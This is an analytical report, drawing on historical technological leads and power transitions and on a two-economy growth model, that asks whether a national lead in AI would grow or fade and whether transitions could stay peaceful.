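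Britain would probably have lost its old advantage anyway. The American and Japanese navies were already working on ships with a full battery of heavy guns, so if Britain had refused to build one, another country would have done so first. By moving early, Britain gained a head start of nearly three years over Germany, whose first dreadnought entered service in October 1909. Germany also had to enlarge the Kiel Canal to get the new ships through, and finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

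The race that followed was expensive, and it helped turn British opinion against Germany. In 1909 the British government agreed to build eight of the new ships in a single year. By August 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17, and Germany had begun to put its army first. The head start helped, but Britain could not have kept its lead without having more shipyards and spending more on its navy than a country with long land borders could.

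The older ships still had some use. Britain and France sent theirs against the Turkish forts at the Dardanelles in 1915, where losing a few mattered less. The case shows how a breakthrough can devalue what the leader already has, as CSET expects of major innovations in general. It does not show what happens when a rival cannot build the new technology, since Germany was one of the few countries that could.

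### Britain's industrial lead and the Opium War

Britain's industrial lead was broader than a single weapon, and the British government tried to stop it from spreading abroad. Skilled artisans could not legally emigrate until 1824, and manufacturers could not freely export machinery until 1843. Neither ban worked well. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs, sailed for the United States in 1789 and soon had a mill running in Rhode Island. Countries with mechanics, capital and a market for cloth could copy British methods, and several did.

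China could not counter Britain's steam warships in time. The East India Company's steamer *Nemesis* had an iron hull, two heavy guns and a draught of about six feet, so it could enter shallow rivers and move against wind and current. In January 1841, near Guangzhou, one of its rockets blew up a Chinese war junk, and the British destroyed eleven junks that day. The next year steamers towed sailing warships up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the river crosses the Grand Canal, which carried grain north to Beijing. After the British cut the canal and threatened Nanjing, the Qing government gave in. The treaty of August 1842 gave Britain Hong Kong, access to five ports and 21 million silver dollars.

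Chinese officials had seen what the steamers could do and tried to copy them. At the mouth of the Yangtze, the British found paddle-wheel boats that men drove by hand from inside the hull. The builders had understood the idea but had no steam engine, and to make one they would have needed foundries, machine tools and people who knew how to use them. The Qing government set up modern arsenals only in the 1860s, after losing a second war.

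No other lead described here had such a large effect, but even this one had limits. Gunboats worked on coasts and rivers, against a government that depended on those waters. In January 1842, seven months before the treaty, Afghan fighters destroyed a British-led army of about 4,500 as it retreated from Kabul through the mountains. Britain also demanded fairly little of China by the standards of conquest. The treaty did not legalise opium, and the Qing dynasty could grant the trade, money and harbour that Britain wanted and still stay in power.

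### Two theories of why leads last or fade

*Dreadnought*'s design spread quickly, unlike that of the gunboats. Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains such differences by two things a state needs to copy a military innovation: the money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and fights. An innovation that is expensive but fits existing forces will spread among rich states. One that requires a thorough reorganisation will spread more slowly, so its first user has longer to benefit from it. States that cannot adopt it look for alternatives, such as allying with a state that has it.

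Germany already had a modern navy, so dreadnoughts cost it a great deal of money but did not require it to rethink what a navy was for. China's experience shows that money alone may not be enough. In the 1880s it bought two German-built battleships larger than anything in the Japanese fleet, but it still lost the war of 1894–95 to Japan. It was short of good ammunition, and its other regional fleets mostly stayed out of the fighting. Similarly, France had tanks and radios in 1940 too, but Germany had worked out how to use them together in *Blitzkrieg*, which CSET cites as an organisational innovation.

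Horowitz's theory concerns weapons and ways of fighting. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks more broadly how technological revolutions change which economy is strongest. He thinks that how widely a state uses a general-purpose technology matters more than whether it dominates new industries such as textiles, chemicals or consumer electronics, although the usual explanation emphasizes dominance. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, has so many applications that it can raise productivity almost everywhere. To use one widely, a country needs many competent engineers who can fit it to a particular mine, mill or office more than it needs a few brilliant inventors.

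Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding, go through his evidence:

- **First industrial revolution:** Britain spread mechanisation across many trades. It had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers, associations that put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanics' institutes that gave night lectures.
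- **Second industrial revolution:** Germany had the star chemists, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. (It also overtook Britain, without a war.)
- **Computers:** Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American firms put computers to use more widely, and American productivity rose sharply in the 1990s.

The Japanese case is the most useful because the two explanations predict different outcomes. If dominance in new industries were decisive, Japan should have overtaken the United States. David Kang, one of the reviewers, offers the simpler explanation that Japan fell short because it had far fewer people and then put off the economic reforms it needed. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since its output reached 71 percent of the American level in the early 1990s, while China's stands at around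 65 percent today. That reply addresses Japan's size better than its delayed reforms. With so few industrial revolutions to study, it is hard to separate the effect of diffusion from everything else happening in these countries.

Daniel Drezner objects that a general-purpose technology can take a generation to raise productivity and is hard to identify beforehand, so a government might learn that it had won or lost only decades after the decisions that mattered. Ding points to attempts to spot such technologies early from patent records. He also concludes that the United States is well placed in AI because it has more people able to apply it, and that Washington worries too much about keeping inventions from China and too little about training engineers.

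In a single sentence of their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the most important objection for AI, asking whether it is a special case because it replaces workers so fast that it could drive its own diffusion. Ding's reply does not address this. If the bottleneck is a shortage of engineers, a system that did their work would remove much of it, and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread might be a poor guide to how fast AI will.

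AI that does its own adapting would also make being first more valuable, provided the leader could keep the system to itself. The leader's economy and armed forces would benefit soon after the breakthrough, without waiting a generation for people to be trained. But a follower that obtained the same system would gain just as quickly, because its shortage of engineers would no longer hold it back. The more of its own adapting AI can do, the more it matters who has access to it, which Ding thinks Washington worries about too much.

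### What decided how much a lead was worth

| Lead | Size | How long it lasted | Could the rival copy it? | How the leader used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear monopoly | A new kind of weapon, but few of them until 1949 | 4 years | Yes, at great expense and with help from spies | To deter, but not to attack |
| *Dreadnought* | One ship, then a few | Nearly 3 years | Yes | To stay ahead in a new race |
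| Steam gunboats in China | Overwhelming on water | Decades | Not for a generation | To force limited concessions |

Of these leads, only Britain's gunboats made a rival give up something it badly wanted to keep. They were also the only lead that the rival could not copy in time, and Britain could use them without much fear of Chinese retaliation. The United States had a more destructive weapon in the atomic bomb, but if it had used the bomb against the Soviet Union, the Red Army could have taken Western Europe.

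Whether a lead is long enough also depends on what the leader still has to do. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but that was too little time to build a large arsenal. Britain got well ahead in dreadnoughts in three years because it already had the shipyards. A six-month AI lead could matter a great deal if the leader can put new models to work at once, but very little if it must first build factories.

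None of these cases shows what a great power would do with a lead that it could use against another great power with little harm to itself. The American example is only partly reassuring, because officials who expected their monopoly to last into the 1950s saw no need to hurry. A government that expected to lose its lead within months would be under more pressure to use it.

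## Why did some past power transitions stay peaceful?

The best-known count of power transitions comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. For his 2017 book *Destined for War*, he looked for every case since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. He found sixteen, and twelve ended in war. He called the danger the Thucydides Trap and warned that the United States and China might fall into it.

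### What the count can show

The four peaceful cases among the sixteen in the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* have little in common. Portugal and Spain divided newly discovered lands by treaty in 1494. Britain gave way to the United States in the early twentieth century. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly during the Cold War. Britain and France came to accept a reunified Germany as the leading power in Europe.

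Allison's team read standard histories, noted each contest between a major rising power and a major ruling one, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* says the aim was to find every case, which would avoid the usual problems of sampling, but acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power.

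Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, objects that without such a measure nobody can tell which cases belong on the list. A state that closed a fifth of the gap in economic output might count if it did so in ten years, or in fifty, or might not count at all. The choice of cases matters a good deal. The project's website named fourteen more candidates, seven of which ended in war, and adding them would change the total from 12 wars in 16 cases to 19 in 30. If war and peace were equally likely, the chance of 12 or more wars in 16 cases would be about 4 percent, but the chance of 19 or more in 30 would be about 10 percent. Among the cases since the middle of the twentieth century, only one in seven led to war.

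Other corrections would leave fewer peaceful cases. The American foreign-policy scholar Kori Schake rejects the case of Germany after 1990, because Germany, Britain and France all relied on the United States for their security. Without that case, twelve of the remaining fifteen transitions ended in war. According to a review of her book *Safe Passage* (Purdue, 2018), Schake also uses a stricter test, under which the leading state must set and enforce the rules between states. By that test, she finds only one peaceful transfer, from Britain to the United States.

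Hanania's more serious objection is that Allison counted states that were already rivals. That is like counting how often the most aggressive people in a bar fight and drawing conclusions about any two strong people. The list also has no comparison group. Showing that shifts in power cause wars would require knowing how often great powers fought when the balance between them was stable, and in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries they fought often. A replication study at New York University adds that war is too crude an outcome and proposes measuring how good or bad relations became instead. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *There is no Thucydides Trap* (2017) argues that the trap is not in Thucydides, which is a fair criticism of the name but does not affect the cases.

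Allison agreed that his list was too small to support claims about laws or regularities. But he had also written in *The Atlantic* that "judging by the historical record, war is more likely than not". The first position is easier to defend, because the cases show that such rivalries have often ended in war but are too few to estimate the odds for the next one.

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) gives a calmer picture, based on eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of states by share of world output. These states frequently retrenched, cutting their commitments to fit their means, and this often worked. How fast they declined explained how far they cut back and in what way.

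### Britain and the United States

The American economy outgrew Britain's in the 1870s and the whole British Empire's by 1916. The two countries came closest to war in 1895, when the United States intervened in an old border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. Schake, interviewed by Nelson in *Bow to the Hegemon*, says the American secretary of state sent London a 12,000-word note claiming that his country's word was law on the continent. Britain replied that it held more territory there than the United States did. Congress unanimously backed President Grover Cleveland at the risk of war, although the American navy had only six ships in the Caribbean.

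In January 1896 Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, warned his finance minister that a war with America in the near future was "something more than a possibility". Within months his government agreed to arbitration. The arbitrators later gave Britain most of the disputed land, so Britain's main concession was to let the United States have a say in the dispute.

Britain then made larger concessions. It gave way over the future Panama Canal, the Alaskan border and fishing rights, and the historian Anne Orde notes that the United States gave nothing in return. The historian Warren Kneer finds that the Foreign Office still pressed the claims of British creditors in Latin America until 1902, when Britain and Germany tried to coerce Venezuela. The reaction in America and Britain ended that policy. In 1901 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, wrote that the Americans could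 easily afford a bigger fleet than Britain's and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out when it calculated how many battleships Britain needed. In 1904 the head of the navy called preparing for war with America "an utter waste of time" because Britain would be sure to lose.

Britain had by then passed up its chances for a preventive war. Salisbury regretted that it had not intervened in the American Civil War, when it could have reduced the United States to what he called manageable proportions. In a talk transcribed in the Henry Jackson Society's *Safe Passage* (2018), Schake suggests that the British government held back partly because it feared Abraham Lincoln could use Irish and Scottish immigrants to stir up trouble in Britain. She has no doubt that Britain would still have won a war in 1895.

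Schake herself thinks the peace held because Britain and the United States had come to see themselves as similar to each other and different from everyone else. Britain had become more democratic, and the United States, after conquering the West, had begun to think of itself as an empire. During the Venezuela crisis, some 350 members of Parliament signed an open letter urging arbitration. She admits that her explanation is impressionistic and rests on a single case.

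The historian Brendan Simms, who spoke after her, doubted that the case was really a transition. He called it "a passing of the torch", because Britain and the United States had wanted broadly the same things since the nineteenth century. If he is right, the case offers little guidance to states that want different rules. But similarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the British were about as much like the Americans in 1901, when they were still defending their creditors' claims, as in 1903, when they had given way almost everywhere.

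The German threat fits those dates better. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898, and Britain wanted its ships closer to home. Schake says that with Germany, Japan and the United States all rising, the Americans looked like the "safe bet". The fleet came too late to explain why Britain compromised in 1896. But the political scientist Jack Levy, in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), accepts that Germany was already the greater danger by then.

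Geography made it safer for Britain to give way to the United States. The United States could threaten Canada and the Caribbean, but it could not invade Britain. Britain also had no ally in the Western Hemisphere to help it resist, so defending its position there would have been expensive as well as unnecessary.

The slow pace also helped, because Britain could give up one interest at a time and see what the Americans did with it. About half a century passed between the 1870s, when the American economy moved ahead of Britain's, and the Washington Naval Conference, which opened in 1921. Five naval powers agreed there to stop building large warships for ten years and to accept fixed ratios between their fleets, as Schake recounts in *A Tale of Two Hegemons*. In her view, this was the first time the United States imposed an outcome Britain did not want.

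Followers of Organski, whose theory holds that only dissatisfied challengers fight, add that the United States was content with the British-led order. It profited from British investment and wanted a larger share of the benefits more than it wanted new rules. Levy finds this plausible but notes that researchers have no accepted way to measure satisfaction. Without one, they risk concluding that a state was satisfied simply because it did not fight.

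### Britain and Germany before 1914

Germany was catching up with Britain in the same years. Its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 percent in 1860 to 14.8 percent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 percent. Between 1893 and 1913 the German economy grew by 90 percent and the British by 56 percent, a relative gain for Germany of only about 1 percent a year. The shift was slow and both governments could follow it in published figures, but that did not keep the peace.

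The American navy nearly tripled its tonnage between 1900 and 1910, yet the British Admiralty tried not to plan for a war against it. Germany's fleet worried Britain more because it would operate in the North Sea. Its architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, intended it to win Britain's respect, but by 1902 Selborne was convinced that Germany was building it for a war with Britain. Britain built more dreadnoughts than Germany and drew closer to France and Russia. It could abandon the Caribbean without endangering itself, but to win Germany's friendship it might have had to give up control of its home waters.

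When Germany backed Austria-Hungary in 1914, it was more worried about Russia than about Britain, so Germany overtaking Britain is too simple an explanation for the First World War. Russia's army was expected to outnumber Germany's by three to one in 1917. New railways would let Russia mobilise in two weeks, while the German war plan assumed six. Although Germany was rising relative to Britain, it was declining relative to Russia, and in July 1914 it behaved like a declining state.

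### The Soviet decline

The Soviet Union was a challenger that fell further behind, and it was never the strongest state. A state trailing in AI would therefore be in a position more like the Soviet Union's than Britain's.

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) documents the Soviet Union's relative decline. Soviet output peaked at 57 percent of the American level in 1970, and even that estimate was probably too high. The growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980, a drop that had taken Britain a generation. By the early 1980s the armed forces were using 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output. In 1987 the Soviet Union made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made nearly 8.7 million. Soviet officers worried about the weapons that American microelectronics would make possible.

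In 1986, a year after coming to power, Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, that the Soviet Union would lose another round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". He cut back Soviet commitments abroad and let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. The Soviet Union broke up two years later without a war against the West.

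Nuclear weapons best explain why the Soviet Union did not attack. They made a war with the West suicidal and made retreat safer, since no one was likely to invade a country with thousands of warheads. They do not explain why Soviet policy changed when it did, because the nuclear balance stayed much the same throughout. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the safety these weapons provided made retrenchment easier to accept but did not cause it.

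In their account, Soviet leaders were choosing between cutting back and carrying on as before. Some generals wanted a crash programme in microelectronics like the earlier one for nuclear weapons, but preventive war was not a serious option. The case therefore shows that a nuclear-armed state can accept a steep decline, but it is weak evidence of what such a state would do if it had an easy way to cripple its rival's technology.

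The Soviet retreat began before Gorbachev took over. This counts against English's view in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth overstate the role of economics and understate that of Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. Trachtenberg recounts in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Soviet leaders had already capped the growth of military spending and, in 1980–81, privately dropped the Brezhnev Doctrine, under which they claimed a right to intervene when a communist government was in danger. Wohlforth sees the same reluctance to pay for the use of force in how they handled unrest in Poland at that time.

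But capping a budget did not require giving up an empire. Another leader might have held on to it for years at a growing cost, and hard-liners did try to remove Gorbachev in August 1991. Economic decline probably made some retreat likely, while Gorbachev's choices affected how far it went and how little force he used to stop it.

Western reassurance came too late to have started the Soviet retreat, but it probably made the retreat easier to complete. The Belfer Center credits arms control, from the first treaty in 1972 to the summits between Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan, with lowering the risk of an accident and building some trust. In 1990 West Germany agreed to limit a united Germany's armed forces to 370,000 and to pay about 12 billion marks towards bringing Soviet troops home.

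### Which conditions would hold for an AI lead?

| Condition | In the peaceful cases | If one state pulled ahead through AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow pace | About fifty years for Britain, fifteen to twenty for the Soviet Union | Doubtful: holds only if capability grows or spreads gradually |
| Visibility | Both sides could follow fleets, factories and growth rates | Partly: data centres are visible, but algorithms are not |
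| Satisfaction with the order | Strong in the United States, late and partial in the Soviet Union | Disputed |
| Protection against invasion | An ocean for Britain, nuclear weapons for the Soviet Union | Yes, as long as the follower's nuclear forces stay secure |
| Something to offer the loser | Little for Britain; money and limits on German forces for the Soviet Union | Yes, if AI creates a great deal of new wealth |

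The dispute over satisfaction is mainly about China. Schake sees none of the similarity between China and the United States that helped Britain and the United States compromise, and in 2018 she would not bet on a peaceful transition. The political scientist Steve Chan, whose book Levy and others review in the roundtable, argues that China has mostly accepted the existing order and that the United States has done more to overturn it. If the United States gained the lead in AI, China's satisfaction would depend partly on what the United States then did to the order.

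Portugal and Spain offer the most hopeful precedent for compensating the loser. When Christopher Columbus returned from the Americas, the pope drew a line through the Atlantic that gave Portugal so little that it rejected the ruling. The Treaty of Tordesillas moved the line west and let Portugal trade with Africa and India. Neither country could sustain another war, and there was enough new territory to satisfy both, at the expense of the people who lived there. AI might likewise create so much wealth that the leader could give the follower a large share and still be better off.

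Time is the condition that an AI transition is most likely to lack. Britain had years to learn what the Americans wanted, and Soviet leaders had discussed their decline for about five years before Gorbachev took office. A follower that lost its position in six months would not have that long. Protection against invasion would then matter more, because a follower that felt safe at home could wait to see what the leader did.

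## Would an AI lead grow or fade?

A follower that expects the leader's advantage to shrink can wait, but one that expects it to grow also expects its own position to worsen with every month it waits. Most earlier technological leads faded as rivals copied the technology, some much faster than others. A lead in AI might grow instead, because a state can use its AI to build better AI.

### What widens a lead and what closes it

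A leader can use its AI systems for AI research. If they produce better systems, the next round of research goes faster. The leader can also learn from the mistakes its models make in use. If a model handles insurance claims in ten thousand offices, its developers have more mistakes to study than a rival with fewer customers does. Even if AI contributed nothing to AI research, profits would pay for chips, data centres and power stations, so the leader could run more copies of its models and earn still more.

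Imitation, by contrast, helps rivals catch up. They learn a lot just from knowing that something is possible, and more from reading papers and hiring people who have done it. Spies can steal designs or a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A company can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone with enough chips can run these "open-weight" models.

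Slow adoption also helps the follower. If the leader's firms and ministries take years to make good use of a new model, the follower may have a similar one before the leader's has had much effect. Ding's theory that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it relies on such delays.

Some of these forces may weaken as AI improves. A laboratory where AI does most of the research has fewer people for spies to recruit. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, so the leader could stop it by keeping its best model to itself. But then it would lose the income from selling that model and have less money for chips.

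### A model of two economies

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when a temporary lead becomes a lasting one. A state has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance soon enough to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, this does not require the leader to be able to dominate anyone.

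The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI technology (x), in how widely their economies use AI, which Sytsma calls deployment (z), and in their hardware for running it (h). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, and doubling the gap again makes it sixteenfold.

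The gaps change at these yearly rates:

- Technology: φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)
- Deployment: ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(0, z − h)
- Hardware: ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first term in each line is the leader's temporary head start, which fades to nothing. Each λ determines whether a gap grows or shrinks on its own. If it is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI by more than imitation can offset. β measures how much developers learn from deployment, ρ how much deployment widens as technology improves, and μ how much extra income goes into hardware. The τ term slows deployment when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows.

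The income gap, y, depends on the technology and deployment gaps and on k, the gap in ordinary capital such as factories:

y = α·k + (1 − α)·(x + z)

Here α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If investors respond quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, k rises to match x + z, so the income gap is also x + z. If they respond slowly, the leader gets 70 percent of the benefit at once and the rest over some years.

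Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The lead then fades only if it passes two tests:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first test fails if one gap reinforces itself faster than the other shrinks. The second weighs the rate of catching up against how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other. A lead can fail this second test even when each gap would shrink on its own, because each keeps widening the other.

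In the case Sytsma calls a "scaling wall", AI progress slows and rivals catch up. λx and λz are both −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The λs sum to −0.5, and their product, 0.0625, is well above β·ρ (0.005), so the lead meets both conditions for fading. The gap would halve in less than three years without feedback, and in about four with the weak feedbacks assumed here. A leader that began twice as rich as the follower would be about 1.4 times as rich after four years and 1.2 times as rich after eight.

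The "development flywheel" has λs of −0.2, so the follower catches up almost as fast as before, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The product of the λs is only 0.04, and β·ρ is 0.81, so the lead fails the second test. Adding the technology and deployment equations together shows how fast it grows:

rate of change of (x + z) = (−0.2 + 0.9)·(x + z) = 0.7·(x + z)

A gap that grows at this rate doubles about once a year. A leader that started 10 percent richer would be 100 times richer after five and a half years. Since λx is negative, this happens without an intelligence explosion.

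The flywheel could not keep doubling the lead every year for long, because deployment would soon need more hardware than is available. When hardware is short, the lead depends on the loop from income to hardware to learning, and it grows whenever β·μ exceeds λx·(λh + μ). With the values Sytsma gives the flywheel, a λh of −0.2 and a μ of 0.1, the lead still doubles, but about every four and a half years.

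A hardware shortage can also turn a growing lead into a fading one. In a case called the "stable gap", the λs are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The gap would double about every five years if hardware were plentiful, but it shrinks when hardware is scarce. It then takes about thirty years to halve, which is too slow to reassure a government much when it is deciding what to do this year.

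### Four thousand simulated leads

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital moved either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations got 500 runs, each covering 20 years. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the leader became at least 100 times richer than the follower and the percentage in which the lead was of the fading kind.

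| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital | Lead fades, fast capital | Lead fades, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 | 39 | 20 | 24 |
| 6 months | 53 | 45 | 20 | 22 |
| 12 months | 57 | 46 | 21 | 20 |
| 24 months | 62 | 58 | 22 | 20 |

If the leader's economy were 100 times the size of the follower's and the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. To open such a gap in 20 years, starting from equality, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's.

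In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached 100-fold. Most of these gaps were still modest after 20 years, with the leader about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made an extreme gap more likely but hardly changed whether the lead would eventually fade. Slow capital mainly delayed the extreme gaps.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, above all the range for λx, so they are not probabilities. That range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so the choice of range alone makes λx positive in five of every eight draws. When λx is positive, AI progress feeds on itself and the lead grows. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Nearly four in five of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-ten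 chance would have to reweight the results, and would then get a 100-fold gap in about one run in eight instead of one in two.

The top of the range, 0.50, comes from a chain of estimates. Software progress has recently had the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months, and automating AI research might make that progress four times as fast. Sytsma then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be about 0.2. There is no historical evidence for β and ρ, which run from 0 to 1.

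The model also simplifies by assuming that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its operators want. Sytsma shows that a decisive economic advantage remains possible if AI still needs people to work with, though deployment would raise output less at first. The model's equations are linear, so the follower does not try harder as it falls further behind. If it did, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, perhaps at a very large size.

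### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also reran the cases that ended in a 100-fold gap, letting the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures to stop the leader from turning its income into more hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", is meant to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platform access.

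| Response | 100-fold gap avoided, AI progress feeds on itself (%) | 100-fold gap avoided, it does not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3 | 30 |
| Medium denial | 6 | 68 |
| Strong denial | 12 | 93 |
| Strong containment | 1 | 19 |

Denial works much better against a lead that depends on investment, because it breaks the loop that sustains the lead. Even strong denial usually delays the 100-fold gap by only a year or so if there is an intelligence explosion. The figures in the right-hand column are rough because they come from just over eighty runs.

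Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. This is a fair reading when AI progress feeds on itself. In that case, strong denial that begins early prevents a 100-fold gap about 25 percent of the time, twice as often as strong denial that begins at a five-fold gap. The conclusion fits the other cases less well, because strong denial there succeeds three times as often as weak denial begun at the same time, and starting it a little later makes little difference.

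The follower may not be able to do any of this. It can deny the leader chips only if it controls part of the leader's supply chain, and it can keep the leader's AI out of other markets only if those countries are willing to go without it. It would also have to recognise the danger early, when a lead that will grow looks much like one that will fade. Sytsma therefore recommends tracking how fast AI is spreading, how much income goes into hardware and how much developers learn from use, as well as which model is best.

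### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (2025) that the leading country might eventually produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

The argument that a lead would grow depends on growth that keeps getting faster. Two countries that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But suppose AI and robots can build more AI and robots, so that each doubling of the economy takes less time than the one before, and the follower stays one year behind the leader on the same path. While a doubling takes eight years, the follower's economy is about 92 percent as large as the leader's. When a doubling takes a year, it is half as large, and when a doubling takes three months, it is about a sixteenth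 as large.

A country that began with a quarter of the world's output would have to grow about 300-fold relative to everyone else to reach 99 percent, or a little more than eight extra doublings. Whether it got there would depend on how fast its economy could double and for how long. Mines, factories and power stations take time to build, and land and energy eventually run short. Davidson also considers the resources of space, which would matter if the leader reached them first.

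Trade and the spread of AI to other countries are the main obstacles to a growing lead. A company that sells access to its AI has a strong incentive to sell to foreigners too, and foreign firms could then use that AI to catch up with the leading country's industries. Davidson therefore thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it tried hard to. Its government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad, perhaps for years. The calculation also doesn't account for other countries possibly using force to stop the leader from pulling ahead.

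Even a large economic lead is only one part of power. CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could add to American or Chinese power or take away from it:

1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems do not do what their operators want
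5. political effects that follow from the other changes

Sytsma's model covers only the first of these. The fourth could hurt the leader most, since a state that hands its economy to AI before its rival does has more to lose if the systems fail. Political effects could also weaken the leader. If its workers had just lost their jobs, it might be richer than its rival but less able to act abroad, which is one reason CNAS wants programmes that cushion the social effects of AGI. New military capabilities could matter more than income, though even a very rich leader would face the follower's nuclear weapons.

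CNAS also points out that AGI adds to a state's power only once it can do something useful more cheaply than the alternatives. Sytsma's model allows for delay through the deployment gap, but it assumes that AI works once deployed.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, are American, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of how far China is behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched the score that the American model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December, no better open-weight model was available, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177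 days behind, so American developers who wanted open weights had reason to use a Chinese model.

Open-weight models have been about four months behind the leading models since January 2026, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI earlier calculated an average lag of three months, so there is little sign that the gap is growing or shrinking quickly.

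The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public but eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private tests are probably the better guide. All these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with such models.

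If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in ability. The four-month lag in Epoch AI's data corresponds to about eight points on its index. If progress became twice as fast in both countries and China stayed four months behind, the gap would be about sixteen points. Davidson makes the same argument on a larger scale.

Distillation may explain part of China's ability to keep up. To the extent that it does, China's position depends on continued access to American models. Distillation could keep China close behind but could not easily put it ahead, because the method works by copying existing models. The newsletter Interconnects gives a commercial reason for the same pattern. Customers keep paying for the best closed models because these become able to do more valuable tasks, while open models make the older tasks cheap. That leaves open models, in its words, "in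 a state of perpetual catch-up".

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The most important number in Sytsma's model is λx, which nobody has measured. Measuring it would require knowing how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of the benefit stays with the leader. By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about the first but very little about the second.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's AI agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness limits how much AI can speed up research overall. If AI did half of all research work instantly and none of the rest, research would go only twice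 as fast.

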